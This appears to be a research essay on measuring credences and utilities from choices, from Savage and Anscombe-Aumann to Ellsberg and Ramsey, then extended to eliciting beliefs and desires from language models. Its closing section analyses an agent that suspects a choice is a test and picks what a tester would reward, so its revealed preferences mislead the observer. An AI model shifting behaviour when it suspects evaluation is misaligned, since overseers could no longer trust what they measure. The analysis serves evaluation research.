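In letters to Savage, Aumann described a man whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through several ways he might react to her death. In one, he thinks success and failure are equally likely, but he would enjoy everything half as much without her. So $100 is worth 100 to him if the operation succeeds and 50 if it fails. A bet that pays $100 on success is worth ½ × 100 = 50. Getting $100 whatever happens is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 75, so the matching chance for the bet is 50/75, or 2/3. The matching chance for a bet on failure is 25/75, or 1/3. These chances add up to one and would be the same for any other sum of money, so he passes every test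 the observer can set with bets. She wrongly concludes that he is twice as confident of success as of failure.

An observer can detect some other reactions by varying the prize. Suppose his wife's death would make Mr. Smith more cautious, so that x dollars would be worth √x to him instead of x. His matching chance for a bet on failure is then about 0.09 if the prize is $100, but 0.25 if the prize is $9, and an observer who tried both would know that something was wrong. If her death would instead make him stop caring about money altogether, his matching chance for failure is 0 whatever the prize, and the observer can't tell this from a firm belief that the operation will succeed. Savage's theory has the same problem. According to Baccelli, even when all of Savage's axioms hold, an observer can safely conclude only that an agent gives some credence to any event that affects its choices.

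This matters a great deal to Mrs. Smith if her husband is a surgeon and she wants his opinion before she agrees to the operation. It also matters to anyone who wants to know his utilities, because an error in his probabilities means an opposite error in them. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict his bets, since all the descriptions that fit his choices give the same predictions.

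Savage responded by describing the prizes more fully. Mr. Smith would then receive "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", and these could have different utilities. But the theory requires him to have preferences over every assignment of prizes to states, including one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails.

Karni's answer was to collect a second set of preferences. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, proposed a theory that finds probability and utility without assuming any connection between the agent's preferences in different states. In the version that Baccelli describes, the observer asks Mr. Smith to rank hypothetical lotteries that settle the operation as well as the money:

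- a half chance that the operation succeeds and he gets $50, and a half chance that it fails and he gets nothing
- a half chance that the operation succeeds and he gets nothing, and a half chance that it fails and he gets $100

The description fixes the chance of success at one half in both cases, so his own opinion about the operation shouldn't matter. If he is indifferent, $100 after a failure adds as much to his life as $50 after a success. The observer already knows from his bets that he values $100 on success twice as much as $100 on failure. The difference in utility fully explains that ratio, so his credences in success and failure must be equal.

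The person's two sets of preferences have to agree about what he prefers within each state. The version in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) also depends on an auxiliary probability that the theorist picks arbitrarily. Karni and Mongin (2000) point out in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* that this version therefore doesn't guarantee a unique answer, whereas Karni and Schmeidler's original system does.

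The main objection to this approach is that nobody can offer Mr. Smith these lotteries. Ranking two lotteries that give his wife different chances of survival also means comparing situations in which he would hold different beliefs, and no actual choice involves that comparison. Karni (2003), in *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities*, calls such preferences introspective. Baccelli accepts the objection but thinks it applies to every complete solution, arguing that preferences can reveal beliefs only if they extend beyond choices. If he is right, an observer who wants to know Mr. Smith's credence will at some point have to ask him a question and trust his answer.

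### The agent can take compound gambles apart

The standard gamble depends on the independence axiom, which the economist Maurice Allais challenged in 1953 with two choices. The first is between a million dollars for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second. Put the utility of nothing at 0. The first choice then implies that

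u(1m) > 0.89·u(1m) + 0.10·u(5m), so 0.11·u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m)

and the second implies that 0.10·u(5m) > 0.11·u(1m). No utilities satisfy both.

Savage initially made the same choices, then decided they were a mistake and corrected them. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, take this as evidence that he meant his axioms as standards for rational choice. That is a reasonable defence of the axiom as advice, but it is less helpful to an observer with a roulette wheel, who needs the agent to satisfy the axiom already.

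This problem affects the measurement of utilities more than that of credences. Suppose an agent values a chance p of Rome at w(p) instead of p, for some increasing function w, and treats the horse race in the same way. If it is indifferent between the Rome ticket and a 0.35 chance of Rome, then w(P) = w(0.35), so P = 0.35 whatever w is. But indifference between Paris and a 0.7 chance of Rome shows only that u(Paris) = w(0.7), which the observer can't evaluate without knowing w. In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992), Mark Machina and David Schmeidler observe that the classical ways of deriving credences from choices all relied on some form of independence, and they propose a definition that does not.

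Reversal of order is the assumption that the agent does not mind whether the wheel spins before or after the race. It fails for anyone who can influence the result of the race. Jacques Drèze made this criticism using the example of an archer who can hit a target 90% of the time if he tries, and can always miss it on purpose. A fair coin decides whether he wins a prize for hitting or for missing. If the coin lands before he shoots, he knows what to aim for, so his chance of the prize is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 1 = 0.95. If it lands afterwards, his chance is ½ whatever he does, so he prefers the coin to land first.

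The two-stage method also assumes that the race and the wheel are independent. Bastianello and Vergopoulos express this assumption through two axioms in their version with two prizes. The first implies that learning the result of the race would not change how the agent ranks bets on the wheel. The second lets an observer replace a bet on the race with an equally good bet on the wheel inside a larger gamble, provided the rest of the gamble depends on an unconnected part of the wheel.

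Sarin and Wakker's single-stage version avoids both issues because the agent bets on either the race or the wheel, never on a combination.

Sarin and Wakker's simpler approach requires them to assume that matching chances add up, which Anscombe and Aumann could prove using reversal of order. Sarin and Wakker acknowledge that some readers will find this assumption too close to the conclusion, but reply that it refers only to preferences, which an observer can check. They also give those readers a second set of axioms based on dominance, the idea that an agent should prefer a gamble that gives it a better chance of good prizes.

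The archer's matching chance is 0.9 for a bet on hitting the target and 1 for a bet on missing it. These add up to 1.9 rather than 1, so an observer using the check would need only two measurements to discover that the method does not apply to him. The single-stage version cannot account for Allais's choices, though, because it keeps the independence axiom for roulette lotteries.

### Unknown odds count the same as known odds

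Daniel Ellsberg's best-known challenge to subjective probability, from 1961, uses two urns. The first contains 50 red and 50 black balls. The second contains 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of them. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but strictly prefer to bet on the first urn.

Let P be such a person's credence that a ball from the second urn will be red, and suppose that they value bets in the usual way. Preferring a bet on red from the first urn to a bet on red from the second means that

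½ > P

Preferring a bet on black from the first urn to a bet on black from the second means that

½ > 1 − P, so P > ½

No credence can be both below and above one half. The prize's utility cancels out because the prize is the same throughout, so assuming that the person has a different attitude to money would not remove the contradiction.

Ellsberg's other case has a single urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or green. Kopylov (2003) describes the typical preferences. People would rather bet on red than on black, which implies a credence in black below 1/3. They would also rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green", which implies a credence in green below 1/3. But the two credences should add up to 2/3, the share of balls that are black or green. These preferences violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that a preference between two bets shouldn't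 depend on what happens in states where both pay the same. The second pair of bets only adds the same prize for green to both bets in the first pair, yet the preference reverses.

In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, the two-urn preferences conflict with independence. Suppose that bets on red and on black from the second urn both have a matching chance of 0.4. A half-and-half mixture of the two bets gives a 0.5 chance of $100 whichever color is drawn, so it is as good as a 0.5 chance regardless of the urn's unknown proportions. But independence requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be as good as either of them, which here means as good as a 0.4 chance.

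In 1989, David Schmeidler defined *ambiguity aversion* as a preference for such mixtures. As Bastianello and Vergopoulos explain, he kept independence only for acts that cannot hedge each other, meaning that if one act pays better in one state than in another, none of the other acts does the reverse. The resulting theory replaces credences with weights that need not add up to one, such as 0.4 for red and 0.4 for black. In a related theory that Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa published the same year, the agent has a set of credences and values each act by the least favourable one. If the credences in red run from 0.4 to 0.6, both colours again have a matching chance of 0.4. In either theory, an observer can still measure the matching chance, but it reflects both what the agent believes and how much the agent dislikes not knowing the odds.

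Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that if you dislike the second urn, you can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. Whatever fraction q of the balls is red, your chance of winning is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, the same as with the first urn, so on Raiffa's argument you have no reason to pay to avoid the second. The argument is a good one if you care only about your chances before the toss. But once the coin has landed, you hold a bet on a particular colour from the second urn, which is what you wanted to avoid. If you care about that, you reject reversal of order, and Raiffa's argument doesn't apply to you. *A general theory of subjective mixtures* (Ghirardato and Pennesi, 2018) develops a framework that allows for people who are not indifferent to the timing of randomisation.

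How common this behaviour is depends on the test. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget between three assets, each paying out in a different state. The subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but they knew only the combined probability of the other two, 2/3. The researchers scored each person on how closely their choices fitted various theories. A score of 0.9 means the person wasted up to a tenth of the budget through choices that did not fit the theory.

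Expected utility with equal credences did about as well in the experiment with unknown odds as in a matching experiment where people knew all three probabilities. But it fitted nobody perfectly when the odds were unknown, and only 28.6% of subjects scored above 0.9. That share rose to 50% when the researchers used whichever of two looser theories fitted each person better, either a model of ambiguity aversion or one that kept equal credences but dropped expected utility. The ambiguity model fitted 42.9% of subjects better, and the equal-credence model 44.8%. On average the aversion was mild. So a single credence seems to be a tolerable approximation for many people, but an observer who measured only one side of a bet would not know whether a given subject was an exception.

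### The agent knows some objective chances

Anscombe and Aumann assume a wheel whose chances are objective and an agent whose credences match them. Many philosophers think a rational agent's credences should match any chances it knows (a norm called the Principal Principle). Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who developed a theory of subjective probability in the 1920s, denied that objective probabilities exist. He thought that people who agree a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads simply share a credence, perhaps because they have all seen similar coins. If so, using chances to define credence looks circular. Savage didn't distinguish objective from subjective probability either. Pawitan and Lee note that his theory treats a coin toss, an election and a finished race alike, as long as the bettor doesn't know the result.

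De Finetti measured credences with money instead. John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins, and Patrick then decides which of them buys the ticket and which sells it. If John's credence is 0.25, he should name $25. At a lower price he might have to sell the ticket for too little, and at a higher one he might have to buy it for too much. The method needs no wheel, but it assumes that each dollar is worth the same to John and that losing $100 matters to him as much as winning it. Pawitan and Lee add that the stakes must be small compared with his wealth. De Finetti thus avoided taking chances as given, but he assumed the utilities that Anscombe and Aumann wanted to measure. Savage assumed neither, but he needed a much larger supply of states.

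Ramsey's alternative starts with what he called an *ethically neutral proposition*, one whose truth or falsity doesn't matter to the agent in itself. Let p be such a proposition, perhaps that a stranger's coin landed heads, and suppose the agent prefers Rome to home. If it is indifferent between "Rome if p, home if not" and "home if p, Rome if not", and P is its credence in p, then

P·u(Rome) + (1 − P)·u(home) = P·u(home) + (1 − P)·u(Rome)

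which simplifies to (2P − 1)(u(Rome) − u(home)) = 0. Rome and home have different utilities, so P must be ½. Nobody has told the agent a chance. The observer can now look for a prize that is exactly as good as "Rome if p, home if not", which must have a utility of ½ on a scale from home to Rome. She can then use p to find the prize halfway between that one and Rome, which has a utility of ¾, and so on. Fishburn credits Johann Pfanzagl with completing Ramsey's outline in the late 1960s.

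The method requires prizes at all of these halfway points, and Baccelli points out that it still faces the problem of Mr. Smith. If every prize were worth half as much when p was true, an agent with a credence of 2/3 in p would pass the test for a credence of one half. The method rules this out by assuming that p is neutral, but the agent's bets can't show whether it is. Ramsey's halfway points also depend on the agent giving a credence of one half a weight of exactly one half. An agent that disliked risk for its own sake might give the better prize a weight of only 0.4, and the prize it liked as much as the gamble would then have a utility of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

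Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Marciano Siniscalchi found a way to locate halfway points without knowing the weight at all. Their method, from *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels*, works with any event that the agent considers neither certain nor impossible, such as rain tomorrow. To find the sum of money halfway in utility between $0 and $100, the observer tries a candidate z and proceeds as follows:

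1. Find the certain sum that the agent likes as much as "$100 if it rains, z if not".
2. Find the certain sum that it likes as much as "z if it rains, $0 if not".
3. Offer a new bet that pays the first sum if it rains and the second if it doesn't.
4. Adjust z until the agent is indifferent between this new bet and "$100 if it rains, $0 if not".

Suppose the agent gives rain a weight of 0.3 and its utility for x dollars is √x. The observer knows neither fact. If she tries z = $25, the first step gives a utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5, which corresponds to $42.25. The second gives 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which corresponds to $2.25. The new bet has a utility of 0.3 × 6.5 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 3, the same as the plain bet on $100. The observer concludes that $25 is halfway in utility between $0 and $100, which is correct because √25 is half of √100.

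To see why this works for any weight, write ρ for the weight on rain. Replacing the sure sums with the bets they match turns the indifference in step 4 into

ρ·u(100) + (1 − ρ)·u(0) = ρ²·u(100) + 2ρ(1 − ρ)·u(z) + (1 − ρ)²·u(0)

Rearranging the equation puts ρ(1 − ρ) on both sides, and it cancels to leave u(z) = ½u(100) + ½u(0). Ghirardato and Pennesi trace the intuition to von Neumann's trick for getting a fair coin from a biased one. One tosses the coin twice and ignores the result unless the tosses differ. This works because heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads, whatever the bias.

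An observer can repeat the procedure to find a prize three quarters of the way up, and then prizes at any other fraction. Mixing two acts in each state by these fractions gives *subjective mixtures*, which can replace the roulette wheel in Anscombe and Aumann's axioms.

The method needs prizes that vary continuously, like money, and several rounds of matching for each halfway point. The weight on rain must also stay the same whatever the stakes. Ghirardato and Pennesi give an example in which the weight changes and the procedure returns 3.84 when the true halfway point is 4. Their own version requires the formula to hold for bets on only one event, rather than on all events as in the original, but the halfway points may then depend on which event the observer uses. The method still assumes state-independent utility. If money were worth half as much to the agent in the rain, the halfway points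 would still be right because the weight cancels. But an observer who read the weight as a credence would underestimate how likely the agent thinks rain is.

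## Is a probability in a prompt a chance, a report or a supposition?

Anscombe and Aumann's agent takes the chances on the roulette wheel at face value, but a language model may not do the same with a sentence such as "There is a 70% chance that Maria Rivera will win the election." Suppose that before reading this sentence the model had a credence of 0.4 that Rivera would win. It could take the sentence in at least four ways:

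| Reading | What the sentence does | Credence in a win afterwards | Weight on a win when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chance | States a fact that the model accepts | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Testimony | Gives somebody's estimate as evidence | Usually between 0.4 and 0.7 | Same as the credence |
| Supposition | Sets up a case to consider | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Instruction | Supplies a number for a calculation | 0.4 | 0.7 |

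Only the last column matters for the standard gamble, which assumes that the agent weights each outcome by its stated probability. An agent that believes the stated probability should do this, but an agent might also do it without believing the probability.

### Chances that a model knows

David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), introduced the Principal Principle with questions about a coin that will be tossed at noon. If you are sure that the coin is fair, your credence in heads should be one half. Now suppose you learn that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but you remain sure that its chance of heads at noon is one half. Lewis's answer is still one half, because the earlier tosses are evidence about the next one only insofar as they are evidence about the coin's chance of heads. Finally, suppose it is afternoon and a fairly reliable witness tells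 you that the coin landed heads. Your credence should now be close to 1, although you are still sure that the chance just before noon was one half.

The earlier tosses are *admissible* evidence, meaning that they affect your credence in an outcome only by way of your credence about its chance. The witness's report is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome more directly. The Principal Principle is

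C(A | X and E) = x

Here A is an outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at that time. C is a reasonable *initial* credence function, which describes an agent's credences before it has any evidence. Meacham (2010), in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, shows why "initial" matters. If C were your current credences and you had already seen the coin land heads, your credence in heads, given that the chance was one half, would have to be both 1 and one half.

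Lewis did not define admissibility exactly. He suggested that facts about the past are normally admissible, as are facts about how chances depend on the past.

Suppose a prompt describes a wheel with ten equal slots, seven of them red. Anything the model has learned about roulette wheels is admissible. If the model treats the description as true and has no information about where the ball lands, its credence in red should be 0.7, and Anscombe and Aumann's first step applies as usual.

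The 70% for Rivera doesn't come from a physical set-up of this kind. Opinion polls are also admissible evidence, so they should not change the credence of a model that is certain the chance is 70%, but they may give it good reason to doubt that the chance is 70%. The model may also have inadmissible evidence. If the election took place before its training ended, its training data may include the result, and the Principal Principle then doesn't require a credence of 0.7, even if that was the true chance on the morning of the vote. Lewis also held that the past is no longer chancy. Once Rivera has lost, her chance of having won is 0, so it is false that there is a 70% chance.

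### Reports that a model weighs

People who read a forecast of 70% in a newspaper usually treat it as somebody's estimate and weigh it against what else they know. A model could do the same with a prompt. Another of Lewis's questions shows how the arithmetic works when you are unsure what a chance is. You have a credence of 0.27 that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5, a credence of 0.22 that it is 0.35, and a credence of 0.51 that it is 0.8. Your credence in heads should be the weighted average:

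0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62

Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 that Rivera's chance of winning is 0.7, as stated in the prompt, and a credence of 0.4 that her chance is 0.4. Its credence that she will win should then be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58.

An observer who uses 0.7 in her calculation when the model's weight is 0.58 will generally get the wrong utilities. She could correct the error if she knew how far the model trusted the prompt, but its choices depend on its trust and its utilities together, so she faces the same problem as with the bet on Rome. A single correction might not be enough either, because trust can vary with the claim. A model could reasonably accept a 70% chance of rain in London and largely ignore a 70% chance that the moon will break up next week. If stated probabilities are testimony, the first step works only when the model defers to them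 completely or has no opinion of its own to weigh against them. Researchers can test whether a model defers completely by stating probabilities that conflict with what it already believes.

### Suppositions and instructions

A homeowner who thinks a flood is very unlikely can still work out what she would save first if one came. To *suppose* something in this sense is to accept it for a task without coming to believe it. A model that supposes a 70% chance of a Rivera win keeps its credence of 0.4 and uses 0.7 to answer the question.

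The Principal Principle also covers chances that an agent only supposes, because it concerns credence *given* that the chance is x. A model that is certain there is no wheel can still have a credence of 0.7 in red, given a wheel with seven red slots out of ten. But if the model knows that Rivera lost, supposing that she had a 70% chance doesn't remove this knowledge, so the model must also suppose that the result is still open.

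*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out four conditions, due to Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, for counting a language model's internal representations as beliefs. The representations should generally be accurate, cohere with one another, occur across different domains and guide what the model does. A supposed 70% guides the model's choices within the task, but it needn't cohere with the model's other beliefs or appear outside the task. An observer could therefore test whether the 70% is a supposition or a belief by looking for it elsewhere, perhaps by asking the model for its own forecast of the election.

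Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for a similar difference inside models playing characters such as Charles Darwin. They used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to measure whether the model represented a statement as true or false. A prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but it had little effect on the model's internal representation of truth. Even training the model on 300 answers in character moved falsehoods that the character would have believed only 0.05 of the way from "false" to "true". The roles did have some effect, because these falsehoods scored closer to "true", relative to where they started, than similar ones that the character would have rejected.

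*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a more mixed result. Whole conversations were replayed to a Gemma model, including one in which the AI comes to describe itself as a god. The model's representations of general facts stayed roughly the same, but its representation of what was factual reversed on questions connected with the conversation. So the contents of a role can come to look like beliefs inside a model, at least on the subject of the conversation. Both experiments concern statements that are either true or false, and a probability that a model is asked to suppose may behave differently.

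If the 70% is an instruction, the model can treat it like a number in a textbook exercise, without imagining anything. The observer's equation still holds if the model multiplies 0.7 by how much it values the outcome. But a model doing an exercise may take the values from the prompt as well. Given a choice between $60 for certain and a 70% chance of $100, it can calculate that 0.7 × 100 = 70 and take the gamble. After enough choices like this, the observer would conclude that the model's utility is proportional to money, when the model had only multiplied the numbers she gave it. This is less of a risk with outcomes that have no price attached.

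Capable models follow numerical instructions when they make decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and specified the probability above which the model should answer yes. They expressed this cut-off in three equivalent ways. A cut-off of one third, for example, could be stated as a probability threshold, as a missed case being twice as bad as a false alarm, or as a bet at two to one. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they compared in detail, kept closest to the instructed cut-offs. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was presented as a bet. The models supplied the probabilities themselves in this experiment, so it is only indirect evidence about how they would use a probability given to them.

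An observer who asks the model how it interpreted the 70% should be careful with the answer. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between options with four attributes, such as the safety and efficacy of a drug, and fitted a simple statistical model to the choices. The statistical model predicted 80% of new choices correctly. But when the language models named the attribute that had mattered most, their answers matched the statistical model's only 61% of the time.

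### Is it enough to choose within a supposed case?

Economists already rely on suppositions when they measure preferences. In Karni's method, Mr. Smith supposes that his wife's operation has a 50% chance of success, and Anscombe and Aumann's theorem requires preferences over tickets that nobody would ever sell. Someone who will never spin a wheel for a weekend in Rome can still say whether she would give up a weekend in Paris for a 70% chance of one in Rome, and her answer depends on how much she likes the two cities. If supposing changes only the probabilities she reasons with, and not her desires, the observer gets the right utilities without changing her beliefs. Supposition may even work better than changing her beliefs, since she has no reason to resist a number she isn't asked to believe.

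An agent that imagines the chances may also imagine someone else making the choice. A novelist can work out what a miserly character would give up for a trip to Rome. If she is careful, the miser's choices will satisfy all the axioms, and an observer could calculate precise utilities from them. But these would be the miser's utilities, and would not show whether the novelist likes Rome.

Language models sometimes answer as people who don't exist. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, quote a GPT model that described its anxiety about public speaking, including a racing heart and sweaty palms. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, proposed describing chatbot behaviour in general as role-play, and Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, developed a related account based on make-believe. Berger and Dung compare such role-play to a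 performance of *Hamlet*. We can explain why Hamlet killed Polonius by what Hamlet believed, without attributing the belief to the actor. An actor also has his own beliefs and desires, but on the strictest version of the view a language model has none and is "role play all the way down". A standard gamble could then measure only a character's utilities.

This objection is strongest when a prize makes sense only for a human. A language model can't spend a weekend in Rome, so if it prefers Rome to Paris, it is presumably answering for someone who can. The objection is weaker for outcomes such as AIs gaining the right to own property, because the question doesn't require the model to imagine being a person.

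A character's utilities may also be worth knowing, because they help predict what the system will do while it plays that character. Berger and Dung report that Chalmers distinguishes playing a character from really having its mental states partly by how persistent the behaviour is. A system that never dropped the character would have the character's *quasi-desires*, which means that attributing those desires to it would explain its behaviour well, whether or not they were desires in any deeper sense. An observer can check for persistence by measuring the same utilities with different wording and in different settings. If they change whenever the prompt suggests a different kind of person, she is probably measuring a role. Stable utilities are harder to interpret because, as Berger and Dung point out, an excellent role-player would behave much like the agent it was playing.

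### Whose desires does the observer measure?

Interpretationists judge whether a system has beliefs and desires by how well these explain its behaviour, so they must first decide what counts as the system. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the interpretationists Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman chose a model as it runs in a particular conversation, because a model's behaviour varies too much across conversations. Goldstein and Lederman predict in their 2025 paper that such an *instance* will try to be helpful, honest and harmless, and will also pursue goals that the prompt gives it. This complicates the standard gamble, because a desire to give the user a helpful answer might explain a choice just as well as a desire for the prize.

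Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about whether language models pursue goals, and find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Smolin and Wilder's results give interpretationists some support for ascribing beliefs to models. For the most capable models, they could predict answers to a range of differently worded questions from a single number for each case, treated as a credence.

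Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires belong to the thread of a conversation. On his view, the user is still talking to the same thing even if the conversation moves between servers or the company switches it to a different model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin disagree about the switch. They argue that a new mind probably takes over, because a model carries rich internal states forward from one word to the next, while a new model has to build its own states from the transcript alone.

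Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that minds belong to *personas*, stable characters with broadly coherent values, such as the helpful assistant that companies train chatbots to be. On one version, a mind lasts as long as a single conversation keeps the same persona. On another, it consists of the mechanisms that produce the persona in every conversation. They describe a study by Gilg and colleagues (2026) that found a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model likes a task. In the default assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model adopted an "evil" persona, the pattern became strong for phishing. If choices follow this pattern, a standard gamble would recover different utilities from the two personas, even though they run on the same model.

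These disagreements affect how many agents there are in an experiment. On Chalmers's view, a researcher who asks each question in a new conversation gets each answer from a different quasi-agent. Transitivity is a condition on the preferences of a single agent, so if one thread prefers Rome to Paris, another Paris to staying at home, and a third staying at home to Rome, none of them has violated it. Fitting one utility function to all the answers assumes that the threads have the same desires. If a mind is instead the set of mechanisms behind a persona, all the answers come from one agent as long as the persona stays the same.

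A researcher can test how much the conversations have in common. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each start. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the starts, but answers after one start usually helped to predict the decisions after another. A similar test for desires would estimate utilities from one set of conversations and use them to predict the choices in another. Asking every question in one conversation would guarantee a single thread, but the model's earlier answers would then be part of the prompt for the later ones.

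## What happens to the utilities if the agent doubts the stated chances?

An agent may doubt what an observer tells it and still maximise expected utility using its own credences. Its choices can then look orderly, but the observer may get the wrong utilities if she calculates them from the stated probabilities. The error depends on whether the agent doubts the stated probability, the prize or the whole offer. The examples below use invented numbers to show each error.

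### Doubt about the number

Suppose an observer tells an agent that it has a probability p of winning a weekend in Rome, and the agent trusts her only partly. It acts on

q = wp + (1 − w)r

where w is the weight it gives to her figure and r is the chance it would have assumed without her. The model that ended up with a credence of 0.58 in Maria Rivera's victory followed this formula, with w = 0.6 and r = 0.4.

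The observer runs a standard gamble with Rome at 1 and staying at home at 0. If a prize has a true utility of u, the agent is indifferent when u = wp + (1 − w)r. Solving for p gives

p = (u − (1 − w)r) / w

and the observer records this number as the prize's utility. With w = 0.8 and r = 0.5, she gets these results:

| Prize | True utility | Utility the observer records |
|---|---|---|
| Day at the seaside | 0.2 | 0.125 |
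| Weekend in Paris | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Weekend in Venice | 0.9 | 1 |

She overestimates every prize above 0.5 and underestimates every prize below it. Venice seems as good as Rome because the agent treats even a stated 100% chance of Rome as a chance of 0.9. For a prize worth 0.95, she would find no point of indifference, because the agent would prefer the prize to every gamble. This assumes that the agent believes "Venice for certain" and doubts only the chances stated in the gambles.

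Some of the observer's conclusions are still correct. The formula stretches the gap between any two of these prizes by the same factor, 1/w = 1.25, so Paris is five sevenths of the way from the seaside to Venice on both scales. She goes wrong only when she compares these prizes with Rome and home, which she put at 1 and 0 by definition.

The same doubt also distorts the second step, where she measures credences. If the agent's credence in an event is P, its matching chance is (P − (1 − w)r)/w. With three horses and a credence of 1/3 in each, every matching chance is about 0.29, and the three add up to 0.875 instead of 1. The sum is off because the agent doubts the wheel's stated chances but applies its own credences about the race in full. If it shrank its credences in the same way as the stated chances, the errors would cancel.

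A race with only two results would hide the problem. If an agent has a credence of 0.35 that our horse will win, its matching chances are 0.3125 for a win and 0.6875 for a loss, which add up to exactly 1. In general, the matching chances of n events that cover every possibility add up to (1 − n(1 − w)r)/w, which is 1 whenever r = 1/n. An agent that falls back on even odds (r = 1/2) therefore fails the test with three events, even though it passes with two.

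The ticket that pays Paris if the horse wins is a better test in this case. The observer uses her two measurements to predict a matching chance of 0.3125 × 0.75, or about 0.23. The ticket is actually worth 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 to the agent, so the agent matches it with a stated chance of (0.245 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 0.18.

### Doubt about a prize

An agent may accept that the wheel gives it a 70% chance of winning a trip to Rome and still wonder whether the trip will ever take place. Let c(x) be its credence that prize x will arrive if it wins it, and suppose that otherwise it gets something worth 0, such as staying at home. Winning x is then worth c(x)u(x), and a lottery is worth

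p₁·c(x₁)u(x₁) + p₂·c(x₂)u(x₂) + … + pₙ·c(xₙ)u(xₙ)

This is the expected value of v, where v(x) = c(x)u(x), so the observer will recover v and mistake it for u.

She can't discover the mistake by testing the axioms. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of *any* function of the prizes satisfies all four of the theorem's conditions. The same is true for horse lotteries, provided the agent's doubts about a prize don't depend on which horse wins. Anscombe and Aumann's formula then holds with v in place of u, and the agent satisfies all five axioms of the modern version.

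Suppose the agent is sure it would get Paris if offered it, but has a credence of only 0.8 that it would get Rome. An offer of Rome is then worth 0.8 to it and an offer of Paris is worth 0.7, so it is indifferent between Paris and a stated chance of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 of Rome. The observer records a utility of 0.875 for Paris instead of the true 0.7. If the agent's credence that it would get Rome fell to 0.6, it would choose Paris over Rome even when the observer offered both for certain, and she would wrongly conclude that it liked Paris more.

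Doubt does no harm if it is the same for every prize, because c then cancels. But lists of outcomes for language models can range from a pet parrot to property rights for AIs, and a model has little reason to find them all equally believable. Doubt also makes bad outcomes look less bad. If a disaster has a utility of −10 and the agent gives it a 30% chance of really happening, it will look like one with a utility of −3, and an observer could mistake the agent's disbelief for indifference.

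The original bet on Rome had the same problem. The observer introduced the wheel to replace an unknown credence with a known chance, but the value of the prize depends on a second unknown credence. This doesn't affect her measurements of the agent's credences about the race, because the value of the prize cancels out of a matching chance.

### Doubt about the whole scenario

A job applicant is offered a perk, either a long weekend off or a training course. The weekend has a utility of 0.6 for her, and the course 0.4. But she wonders whether the offer is a test of her commitment. If it is, choosing the course will get her the job, which has a utility of 1, and choosing the weekend will get her nothing.

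Let e be her credence that this is a test. An option is then worth

(1 − e)U + eV

where U is its value if the offer is what it appears to be and V is its value if this is a test. With e = 0.2, the two options are worth

weekend: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48

course: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52

She takes the course, and an observer who assumes she believes the offer infers the opposite of her real preference. Any suspicion above one in six would be enough to make her take it. The smaller the difference in U and the larger the difference in V, the less suspicion is needed.

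Suspicion is harmless when V is the same for every option. In a standard gamble with Rome at 1 and home at 0, the agent is then indifferent when

(1 − e)u(x) + eV = (1 − e)p + eV

The two terms in V cancel, and dividing by 1 − e leaves u(x) = p. So an agent that is 90% sure that nothing will come of its choice can still reveal its utilities accurately, as long as it is equally sure of this for every choice. Measuring them may take longer, though. If the agent's answers are noisy and the noise stays the same size, a gap in utility that would have produced the same choice 84% of the time produces it only 54% of the time, because the doubt shrinks the gap to a tenth of its size.

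If V varies, the error depends on what the agent thinks a tester would reward. Suppose it thinks a tester would give a reward worth 1 for choosing the certain option, whatever the prizes. It is then indifferent at p = u(x) + e/(1 − e). With e = 0.2, this adds 0.25 to every measured utility, so Paris comes out at 0.95. If the agent thinks the tester would instead reward it for taking the gamble, Paris comes out at 0.45.

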